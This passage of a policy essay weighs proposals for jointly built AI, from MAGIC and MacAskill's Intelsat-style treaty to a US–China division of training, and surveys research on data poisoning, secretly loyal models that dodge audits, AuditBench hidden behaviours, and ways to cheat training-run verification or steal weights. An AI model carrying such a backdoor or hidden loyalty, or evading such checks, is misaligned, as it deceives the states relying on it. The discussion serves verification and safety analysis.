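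The strength of the security argument is hard to judge. The US National Academy of Sciences, which held the American membership, reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay. Congress rejected the administration's other reasons but left the judgement on security to the president. According to McDonald, some people think the classified record clearly justified the decision, while others call it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

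The National Academy of Sciences left the institute at the end of 1982. Because membership did not depend on the government, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could take over the American place on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million that year, 57 per cent of the American dues. The British member, the Royal Society, left and never came back. Soviet leaders had also decided to withdraw, but the institute's Soviet chairman, Jermen Gvishiani, organised a campaign that changed their minds.

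The White House renewed its support for IIASA at the end of 1989, after American officials concluded that security was no longer a reason to stay out. The institute had changed its computer connections to meet American concerns, but the Cold War was also ending. President George Bush wanted international research on climate change, and IIASA already had scientists from East and West who could do it.

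## Proposals for a jointly built AI and the precedents they use

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many ways for states to develop AI jointly, often calling the result a "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase, according to an AI-drafted reply to a reader under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* (2026). The reply lists four meanings of the phrase: a public counterweight to commercial AI companies, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to give Europe more computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models.

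Only a joint project to build models would give two rivals an AI that both had helped to make. Very few of the detailed proposals for such a project would include both the United States and China from the start.

### A safety centre and a single permitted developer

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a research centre modelled on CERN and ITER, which they called an AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and computing power, but would study AI models that companies had already built. Its staff would look for ways to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and wanted broad membership in the long run. China could join later, though they also suggested restricting membership to protect the models.

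A researcher with enough access to study a model may also be able to copy it, so companies have good reason to refuse that access. Outside researchers can test a model's behaviour without holding the weights, but they need the weights to study its internal workings. Ho and colleagues thought older models might be good enough for much of that research.

They also described a separate body, based on vaccine partnerships and the international nuclear fuel bank rather than CERN or ITER, that would acquire or develop frontier models and share them widely. They speculated that a "technologically empowered neutral coalition", meaning one that stood apart from the rival states rather than one the rivals had formed together, might make an AI race between states less dangerous.

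*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid anyone else to use more than 10^24 computing operations to train a model, and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. This limit was strict even then. OpenAI had used about 20 times as much computing to train GPT-4, by the estimate in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

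Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project, so both would be part of it. They wanted a neutral location, such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both countries. They cited CERN and ITER to show that states can control a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place.

The two precedents fit the proposed AI facility poorly. CERN's members do not forbid other countries from building accelerators, and they publish what they learn. The AI facility would need a worldwide ban and extreme secrecy. Its scientists would work in separate groups, under non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison.

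Secrecy would also limit what members gained by joining. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that many states take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. A state that accepted the ban without sending researchers would know little more about the model than an outsider. They did not address whether governments would accept this arrangement.

### Laboratories without the United States or China

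*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The founders would be members of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The total is roughly eight or nine times what CERN's members pay over three years.

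The design borrows less from CERN than its name suggests. A legal analysis commissioned by the think tank compared CERN's legal form with five others and recommended an EU "joint undertaking", which can mix public and private money and pay competitive salaries. Petropoulos and colleagues took much of the research structure from ARPA, the American defence agency that gives programme directors unusual freedom. From CERN they took tiers of membership, so that partial members could work on less sensitive projects. They also wanted clear rules for suspending and expelling members, which ITER and the space station lack.

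*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources that could not stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would exclude the United States, which then controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and China, which had about 15 per cent.

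Abecassis and colleagues worried that other countries would have to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind. A foreign supplier could copy sensitive data, withdraw its service or build its own values into the model. The bridge powers could train a model of their own by pooling their chips, researchers and data. They cite CERN, Airbus, ITER, Intelsat and the Human Genome Project as precedents, and their plan would let members contribute in kind.

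Building such an AI without the United States looks difficult. In October 2025 the other G7 countries together had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. They acknowledged that the partnership would need American chips, so the US government could obstruct it without being a member.

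Their figures on talent are also less encouraging than they look. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people born elsewhere who have spent their careers in America, and the figure does not show how many would leave.

A European laboratory or a partnership of bridge powers could give other countries more independence. But if the United States and China later used a model built by either one to settle a dispute, they would be trusting a third party, much as they might trust a foreign mediator, without having seen the model's training from the inside.

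### Merging the leading projects

Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies and countries gradually merge their frontier AI work into one civilian project. The members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then pool their resources to build much more capable models. Finally, they would share the benefits around the world, partly by releasing weaker versions of the models.

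It matters that the members secure their best methods before combining them, because a merged project would be an attractive target and a thief could otherwise steal everything at once. A large lead would also let the project slow down when its safety researchers needed more time.

The coalition would start small, so the United States and China might not both join at first. Brundage accepted that they had little or no trust in each other, but argued that a global project could not ignore either country. He left open what to do about military uses, which he called one of the hardest parts of the plan.

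Brundage also warned that a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to delay the joint one while it caught up. ITER's members do not have this problem to the same degree. As a partial remedy, he suggested letting randomly chosen people make some of the decisions. This would make it harder for one government to obstruct the work, but governments might not give such people authority over a technology that affects their security.

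Demis Hassabis supported a similar idea in January 2026, when he ran Google DeepMind. He has since become its chair, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. At Davos, he told an interviewer that he would probably support a pause in AI development if every other company agreed, and that he hoped for "an international CERN equivalent for AI", where leading scientists would complete the last steps together.

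Hassabis immediately added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* China would therefore have to take part. But he was describing something he wanted, not a plan with members, a budget or voting rules.

### A design based on Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He includes a draft treaty but warns that the details are "almost certainly off-base".

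MacAskill's preferred precedent is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American member, the company Comsat, began with 61 per cent. The founders started quickly under an interim agreement and replaced it in 1973. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, so Intelsat is better evidence for co-operation under American leadership than for co-operation between rivals.

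MacAskill's AI project would also start with a small group and an interim treaty. The members would replace the treaty within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry.

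MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he assumed that the United States would refuse to include it, but China could join later. He also left out Taiwan, despite its importance in making chips, to make China more likely to join.

The project would divide its equity as follows:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
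| Later members and investors, including companies | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it did not attack members or train a model with more than 10^27 operations without permission. This limit is a thousand times the one in the 2023 proposal for a single developer. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude other countries from trade in AI.

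The project would pay one or more companies to develop its models, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Half of the computing power would be in the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

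MacAskill thought the United States might accept these limits in return for money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. He admitted such threats look unlikely today, but expected governments to behave differently if they thought AGI was close.

### Who could pass or block a major decision

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone because these questions would need only a simple majority. Major decisions include which company builds the model, when to deploy it and what limits to set on its values. MacAskill wanted those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, so the rules for major decisions would affect whether other countries could trust the AI.

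A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If every share carried a vote, the United States would be 14.7 percentage points short of two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, so all nine together could just reach the threshold. If the eight had equal shares and one disagreed, the United States would need votes from members other than the founders.

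The United States could block any major decision with its 52 per cent of the votes. The other countries could block one by votes alone only if together they held more than a third of the total, or about 70 per cent of the votes not held by the United States. China could not do so alone even if it bought the entire 23 per cent on sale.

But not every share would carry a vote. Companies could buy equity without voting rights, and MacAskill did not explain whether the project would then recalculate the remaining votes to add up to 100 per cent. If it did, the American share would rise sharply:

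| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Two-thirds without any other country? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 23% on sale, if companies buy it | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | Yes |

The founders might hold all the votes at first, since the project would sell the 23 per cent in stages. It is also unclear whether a country in good standing that had not joined would have a vote.

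The requirement that the founders separately approve major decisions is therefore the most important protection against American control. Any four founders, such as Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, could use it to block a decision, however little equity they held. Yet the draft treaty omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States might be able to remove the rule against loyalty to a single country without anyone else's consent.

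The founders would still have some physical control. Four of them could keep the weights locked, and six could unlock them without the United States. If each founder could use the kill switches alone, even New Zealand could stop a data centre, a much stronger power than its vote. MacAskill intended these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project after it had built AGI, but they would work only if American officials could not bypass them in data centres on American soil.

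China would have little control over MacAskill's project. It would have no part in the founders' approval, no share of the encrypted weights and no access to the kill switches. At ITER, by contrast, it has the same status as the United States and can veto an increase in the total budget. China might join MacAskill's project for the profits and trade, but it would have little reason to regard the AI as partly its own.

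### The F-35 as a precedent

Belfield rejected CERN, ITER and the space station as models for frontier AI because they were scientific projects "without significant dual-use implications". This is too strong, since the United States brought Russia into the station partly to stop Russian rocket expertise from spreading, and ITER has rules against using its technology in nuclear weapons. But Belfield is right that AI matters much more to the balance of power than any of these projects, and that a stolen model would be easier to use than a stolen reactor part.

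Belfield therefore considered a joint American–Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". He preferred a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, similar to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, with subcontractors in several countries. Belfield described three tiers of partners, differing in how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got their aircraft.

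The F-35 programme gave the United States much more control than it has at ITER. In 2019 it removed Turkey, a NATO ally that had helped to pay for the aircraft, because Turkey had bought a Russian air-defence system. ITER's members have no power to expel Russia. The F-35 programme also had notorious delays and overruns, which Belfield acknowledged. He put its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, but that figure is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet.

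Belfield expected the United States to make the final decisions in the AI partnership. It would consult its allies but not give them votes, so they could complain or leave but not overrule it. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. The partners would begin with a pilot project, build larger systems if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

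An allied project might still reassure China more than a purely American one. Belfield argued that the United States would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret if it had to persuade several allies and companies to go along. The partners would also have to tell each other when a training run would start and what data it would use. They could pass some of this information to China, along with edited safety assessments, without giving away the model. In the last stage of Belfield's plan, the project would become a place for arms-control checks with adversaries.

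Whether this would work depends on how independent of the United States the allies seemed to China. China might not see Britain or Japan as much of a check on the United States, especially if Washington only had to consult them. Some American supporters of an alliance also have openly competitive aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" over authoritarian states, as Nonzero recounted. An alliance with that purpose would make China more suspicious, however many members it had.

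Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He put the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. He did not rank a project that included China, so his ranking does not show how much safety or trust such a project might add.

### Doubts about repeating CERN

Chatham House, a London think tank, has asked whether governments could manage AI's problems through "depoliticized cooperation", as they did in physics at CERN. CERN's founders had the advantage that their subject had no direct military use and that no accelerator industry had its own plans for the technology.

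AI has large companies, paying customers and immediate military uses. Governments could choose a less sensitive subject, such as safety research, but that would give them a research centre rather than a shared frontier model. But CERN is only one precedent, and the space station's partners admitted Russia when they already had expensive hardware, established contractors and strong military interests.

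Bureaucracy is a better-supported worry, given ITER's record. Brundage agreed that a joint AI project could become slow and ineffective, and suggested leaving work such as chip design to companies that already do it well. He also wanted the members to plan how to close the project if it failed. MacAskill accepted that bureaucracy might let a competitor overtake the project or lead to mistakes with a dangerous system.

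Neither answer solves the problem. A government that feared falling behind would want the project to move quickly, but it would also want time to check what its rivals were doing. ITER's members could wait 18 months for a site without losing a military advantage, but AI developers might release several new models in that time.

### Inspection instead of joint development

*A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead* argues that no realistic version of a CERN for AI would do much for safety. A new European laboratory could be built, but it would probably lag behind the leading companies and would not slow them down. Merging those companies during a pause would do much more for safety, but the author doubts that their leaders would agree.

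The essay instead calls for a treaty limiting dangerous AI, followed by an agency to check compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hassabis called for such a body at a summit in India in 2026. The essay's argument assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of enforcement and political will. Someone who thinks researchers do not yet know how to make advanced AI safe has more reason to support a joint laboratory.

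A proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2024) would put frontier training in one joint facility and create an inspection agency to supervise how the facility shared its models. Only countries that accepted limits on their computing could import large numbers of advanced chips.

Inspection would be easier for the United States and China to accept than joint development because neither would have to teach the other how to build its models. But inspection would not give them a shared AI for jobs such as checking compliance with a treaty.

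### American–Chinese diplomacy in 2026

China and the United States have worked harder to organise their own partners than to build AI together. In July 2026 China led the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. AXRLab's *The dark forest of AI cooperation* (2026) reports that 29 countries joined and that President Xi Jinping gave a major speech at the accompanying conference. AXRLab nonetheless doubted that governments would co-operate enough to share the most powerful AI widely.

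The United States leads a group called Pax Silica, whose members co-operate on the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI developers need. Its members control much of what a joint laboratory would need, though the group is not itself a laboratory. Several of them, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, are also on MacAskill's list of founders. An allied project could therefore build on existing relationships, while a project with China would start with almost none.

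Official talks between the American and Chinese governments have had much narrower aims. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was useful, but it didn't require either side to disclose how its models worked or let the other inspect them.

Separate groups can still co-operate later, as CERN and the Dubna institute did. But their early exchanges involved a few scientists and research that both sides could publish. To train a frontier model jointly, the United States and China would have to share far more, much of it material that they now try to keep from each other.

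## Dividing AI development between two rivals

The United States and China could divide the work of training a frontier model into stages, much as ITER's members divided the reactor into packages. One might supply chips and the other data, or each might supply half of both, but dividing the model itself would be much harder.

### One set of weights

Europe's Columbus laboratory is a separate module of the International Space Station, so the crew can close its hatch and engineers can trace a fault to it. A trained AI model has no such separate parts for each partner. Each batch of training text slightly changes a large share of the weights, and later batches change the same weights again, so nobody can pick out the weights that came from Chinese data. A flaw in one partner's contribution can affect how the model handles almost anything.

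A jointly trained model would be easy to copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with 12 billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes, which a 5-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in under 40 seconds. A model a hundred times larger would take about an hour. If Europe left the space station, it would own only its Columbus laboratory, but a state that left an AI project with a copy of the weights would have the whole system, including its rival's contributions.

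### Chips and data centres

Computing power is the easiest contribution to keep separate. A state can run a training job on its own chips without explaining how it made them. The partners only have to agree on the software the chips must run, the precision of the arithmetic and the speed of the links between sites.

The chips used to train a model can differ in type and location. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a way to train one model on several groups of chips. Each group trains its own copy on its own share of the data. The group regularly sends its weights, a fragment at a time, to a central program, which combines them with the other groups' weights and sends back the result.

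Models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as conventionally trained models, though their training used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. One test combined two types of Google chip, even though the slowest groups ran 18 per cent behind the fastest. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Frontier models are much larger, but an American and a Chinese data centre could probably train a model together across the Pacific.

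Google designed the system so that if one group of chips breaks down, the others keep training. Between rivals this would be a weakness, because every group holds a full copy of the model and either state could disconnect and finish the training alone.

Chips are also hard to check. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that neither state will trust a processor it did not make itself, even after inspecting it. Few states could make the most advanced chips on their own because, as Belfield points out, many steps in the supply chain each depend on one to three companies.

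### Training data

Public text reveals little about the state that contributes it. A model for checking compliance with a treaty would also benefit from satellite images and sensor records, but these could show a rival how much the contributing state can detect.

Google's method would let each state keep such data at home, train on it there, and send only the resulting weights. But the other state would have to accept changes to the shared model without knowing what had caused them.

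Very little data can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Limiting each partner to a small percentage of the data would therefore give little protection.

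Suppose 250 altered documents would also be enough in a data set of a billion. An inspector who read a million documents at random would have a 22 per cent chance of coming across at least one altered document. Reading 12 million would raise the chance to 95 per cent. AI models could read that many, or even the full billion, but they would also have to recognise the altered documents.

There is some evidence that inspecting training data can reveal tampering. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician under narrow conditions. They then asked another AI model to rate samples of the training data for anything worrying. It picked out altered examples even when these made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than when there were more. The altered examples stood out because they encouraged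 serious harm. Text that slightly favoured one state's reading of a treaty would be much harder to spot.

Rivals would want to read each other's training data, which would rule out using their most secret material. They could agree to train only on data that each was willing to show the other.

### Training code

The code that runs the training contains much of what a leading developer knows, such as how to make thousands of chips work together and how to adjust the weights efficiently. A partner that supplied this code would be teaching its rival to train models. The partner couldn't hide the code behind an interface, as a company can hide the inside of a pump, because the rival would need to read the code to check it.

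Reading the code might not settle the matter either. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design sensitive components together, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector, and justify each design choice. Their proposal is for security hardware, but the same method would suit training code. The partners could also start from code that is already public, which would reveal less and give both sides' engineers something familiar to review.

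### Checking a pretraining run

The state that runs the pretraining could secretly use data or code other than what it declared. The other state can test for this without watching every chip. The first state saves the weights at regular intervals, as *checkpoints*, and hands over a digital fingerprint of each, so that it cannot change them later unnoticed. The other state then picks some intervals at random and repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each to see whether it reaches the checkpoint at the end.

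If the run has 1,000 intervals and the trainer cheated in ten of them, repeating 50 would give the checker about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. This would take 5 per cent of the original computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such tests with sensors that measure, for example, how much electricity a data centre uses. If the declared work does not account for all the electricity used, the trainer may be running something else.

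Repeating a training run to check it has two weaknesses. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to accept small mismatches, and a cheater might hide changes within that margin. The test also confirms only that the declared data and code produced the weights, so a run would pass even if the declared data included 250 altered documents.

In a joint project, both states might already have the data and code, so each could check the run by repeating parts of it on its own chips. Rivals who wanted to keep their data and code secret would need a more elaborate method. In Cankaya's design, devices record the traffic between chips, but the checking state at first receives only fingerprints of the records. It later chooses some of the records at random, and the other state must enter them in full into a sealed environment. Separate computers there repeat the work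 and compare their answers, and only a result in an agreed format comes out.

The design is still a draft. Guards would have to stop anyone tampering with the equipment, and the two states would need a procedure for handling mismatches, which could result from cheating or a harmless hardware fault. Mathematical proofs that a computation took place as declared would avoid some of these problems, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

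Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but expected that states could evade the technical checks until researchers had done much more work on them. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner. A joint project would help because scientists from both states would see the work every day, although they might not notice a change that a colleague had carefully hidden.

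Rival states may have to give inspectors physical access to their chips even if they don't develop AI jointly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development. They would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and they acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information. Two states unwilling to accept such access would be unlikely to agree to train a model together.

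### Post-training and the specification

Before post-training, the partners would write a *specification*, a document that sets out how the model should behave. This stage is the most like ordinary diplomacy, because both sides can read the text, argue over each sentence and refuse to sign. Neither has to reveal how it trains models.

The work divides less cleanly once the two states put the specification into practice. A sentence such as "report a violation only when the evidence is strong" leaves open how the model should treat a blurred photograph of a missile site. The people who write the examples and grade the answers settle such questions thousands of times. If one state wrote the specification and the other did the grading, the second would probably have more influence over the model.

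Post-training can also undo some of the effects of pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested whether altered text could make a model prefer one of two named entities. In a very small model with 65 million weights, the preference rose from 55 to 74 per cent when altered text made up a thousandth of the pretraining data. Ordinary post-training then removed about 60 per cent of the effect in that model, and more than 85 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

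Frontier models may behave differently, and the experiment did not test backdoors designed to survive post-training. But the result suggests that the last state to train the model would have an advantage over the one that supplied the pretraining data, because it could remove the other's slant or add its own. Lamerton and Roger planted their secret loyalties after the models had been through ordinary training.

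The two states would therefore have to do the last stage together. Mixed teams could read the examples, but reading every answer would be impractical if the model produced millions and another model graded them. The states would also need to inspect the grading model, which could itself be biased.

### Testing the finished model

Testing requires much less contact between the two states. Each can send questions to the model and study the answers, while keeping its best questions secret so that nobody can train the model on them. But the tests are not yet good enough to make up for weak checks at earlier stages.

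For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool.

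The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best methods of questioning it. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a stronger one might find more. But ten guesses per attempt was generous, because a diplomat who had already made nine false accusations against a rival would not be taken seriously on the tenth.

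Lamerton and Roger's results are worse. Five standard techniques never detected the secret loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician it favoured. Telling them when it appeared made no difference. American auditors of a model built with China would obviously suspect a loyalty to China, so the tests in which the auditors knew the beneficiary are more relevant to them. Even in those tests, no technique succeeded more than 17 per cent of the time on any model.

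Access to the training data seems to help more. In a 2025 exercise, four teams of researchers tried to find a goal that others had planted in a model. The three that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The team without the data failed. This supports the case for building models jointly instead of only inspecting them.

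Companies that can examine their own models freely still have trouble understanding them. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that fully explaining how the company's models work internally had proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Two rivals should not expect to do better with a model that one of them may have tampered with.

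### Hosting and split control of the weights

The state hosting a shared model could copy its weights, secretly replace them, or read the other state's questions and learn what it suspects. The two states could try to prevent this by making the model unusable unless both agreed.

One method is to encrypt the weights and split the key between the two states. If the key is 58, a computer could give one state a random number, say 91, and the other 67. The numbers add up to 158, and the last two digits are the key. Neither state can learn anything about the key from its own number. MacAskill's plan for Forethought would use a more complex version of this.

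Splitting the decryption key protects a stored model much better than a running one, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the whole model is then in a machine that somebody controls.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The chip keeps data and weights encrypted outside a protected area and produces a signed statement of which program it is running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that doing this for a large model takes careful design, because many chips must exchange data and staff must still be able to monitor them. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right settings, Nvidia's Blackwell chips run almost as fast in this mode as without it.

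Chip security may fail when the host is hostile. SecurityWeek reported on an attack called TEE.fail, which broke the protections on recent Intel and AMD processors and, through them, the signed statements from Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to stop attackers who have physical access. That limit may be acceptable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but a rival state that hosts the chips has physical access every day.

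*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger hardware: a sealed enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that can read everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the secrets inside. Aarne and Petrie suggest a version for rival blocs with two such processors, one made by each side. The device would shut down if the two processors' outputs did not match, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to compromise it. The two sides might also nest two enclosures, one made by each bloc.

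This hardware is at an early stage. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* mentions a successful demonstration and about $4 million in funding for these projects in November 2024, which is tiny for something two nuclear powers would have to rely on. The hardware would also need to be almost perfect. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one device in a thousand at random. If a cheat altered 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. But they note that stealing a model might take only one altered device, which the test would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding.

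### A model that nobody holds whole

Another approach is to split the model itself between the two states. A model's weights are arranged in *layers*, each of which works on the output of the one before. One state could hold the first half of the layers and the other the second half, both during and after training, so that neither could run the model alone.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) develops this idea for large groups of strangers who train a model together. One participant might leave and rejoin under different names until it has collected every part, so the system keeps changing the parts in ways that cancel out.

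In a simplified example, one part multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, so together they multiply by 30. The system doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it multiplies the first by 4 and divides the second by 4, giving 48 and 0.625. Each pair still multiplies to 30, but a thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 gets 7.5, which is useless. The real system does this with large tables of numbers and then discards the multipliers.

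Long and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights without noticeably affecting their performance. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the running model by about 3 per cent. A thief who joined mismatched parts and tried to repair the result by further training needed at least 60 per cent of the text required to train a model from scratch.

The system assumes that any attacker has only a small share of the computing power, but two equal rivals would each have half. The constant changes would help against a state that stole the other half piece by piece, but not against one that copied it all at once, because that state could match it with its own half from the same moment.

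A government might also be willing to pay for the repair. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If the 60 per cent held for that run, rebuilding the model would cost at least $4 billion, which either the United States or China could afford.

Splitting the layers between distant countries would also be slow. The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece has to pass through both halves. Over 10,000 kilometres of cable, the return journey takes about a tenth of a second, so an answer of 1,000 pieces would take at least 100 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a treaty report, but training would also require the halves to exchange large amounts of data at every step. Putting the two halves in neighbouring buildings would be easier.

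### Export controls on both sides

American controls mainly affect the chips. In 2025 the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues. They suggested that the United States might be able to replace some of the broad bans if it could verify how buyers used the chips.

China has proposed export controls on AI models and the knowledge needed to make them. The draft list, published on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to letting foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source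 technology would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Together, the controls make it hard to host a joint model anywhere. American chips might not be allowed to go to China, and a restricted Chinese model would need permission to leave the country. Under Chinese law, the easiest arrangement would be for China to host the model and let Americans use it remotely, but this would give the United States the least control. The exemption for public technology is another reason to start from public code.

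Both governments could issue licences if they wanted the project enough. They would need to settle the licensing in the founding agreement to avoid the kind of dispute the space station's partners had. Article 19 of the station's agreement made the duty to share interface data subject to national law, and the partners then spent years arguing about American export rules.

### One possible division of labour

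Suppose the two governments grant the licences and build two neighbouring halls in a third country. They want a model that can check compliance with a treaty, and they divide the work as follows:

| Stage | Who does the work | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each state equips one hall | Guards from both states control access |
| Training data | Each state supplies half | Each reads all of it and can reject any document |
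| Training code | A mixed team adapts public code | Both states approve every change |
| Pretraining | Each hall trains half of the layers | A jointly guarded third room repeats random stretches |
| Post-training | A mixed team writes and grades the examples | Both states approve the specification and the grading model |
| Testing | Each state tests separately | Either can refuse to approve the model |
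| Hosting | Each hall runs its half of the layers | Neither can run the model alone |

A difference in speed between the two halls would probably cause the first failure. Google's method can handle chips that run at different speeds because each group has its own copy of the model. Here every step has to pass through both halls, so the faster hall would wait for the slower one. The partners could give the faster hall more layers, but it would then hold more than half of the model.

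The third room is a more serious problem. Its computers need both halves of the weights to repeat a stretch of training, so during the test the room contains the complete model, which the two halls were meant to keep divided. One altered device might be enough to steal it. Without the room, each state would have to trust the other's account of how it had trained its half.

The same conflict affects testing. Either state can question the model while both halves are running, but to study its internal workings, it would need to see the other's half. Losing that access may matter little for now, since questioning worked better than studying internal workings in the AuditBench experiments. It would matter more if tools for examining weights improved.

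The ban on secret training data would also make the model worse at its job, because it would learn only from images that both states were willing to show and might then have to judge much sharper ones. Either state could later submit a secret image as evidence, but it would be giving the image to its rival if the rival owned the hall that runs the model's first layers, since that hall receives the image.

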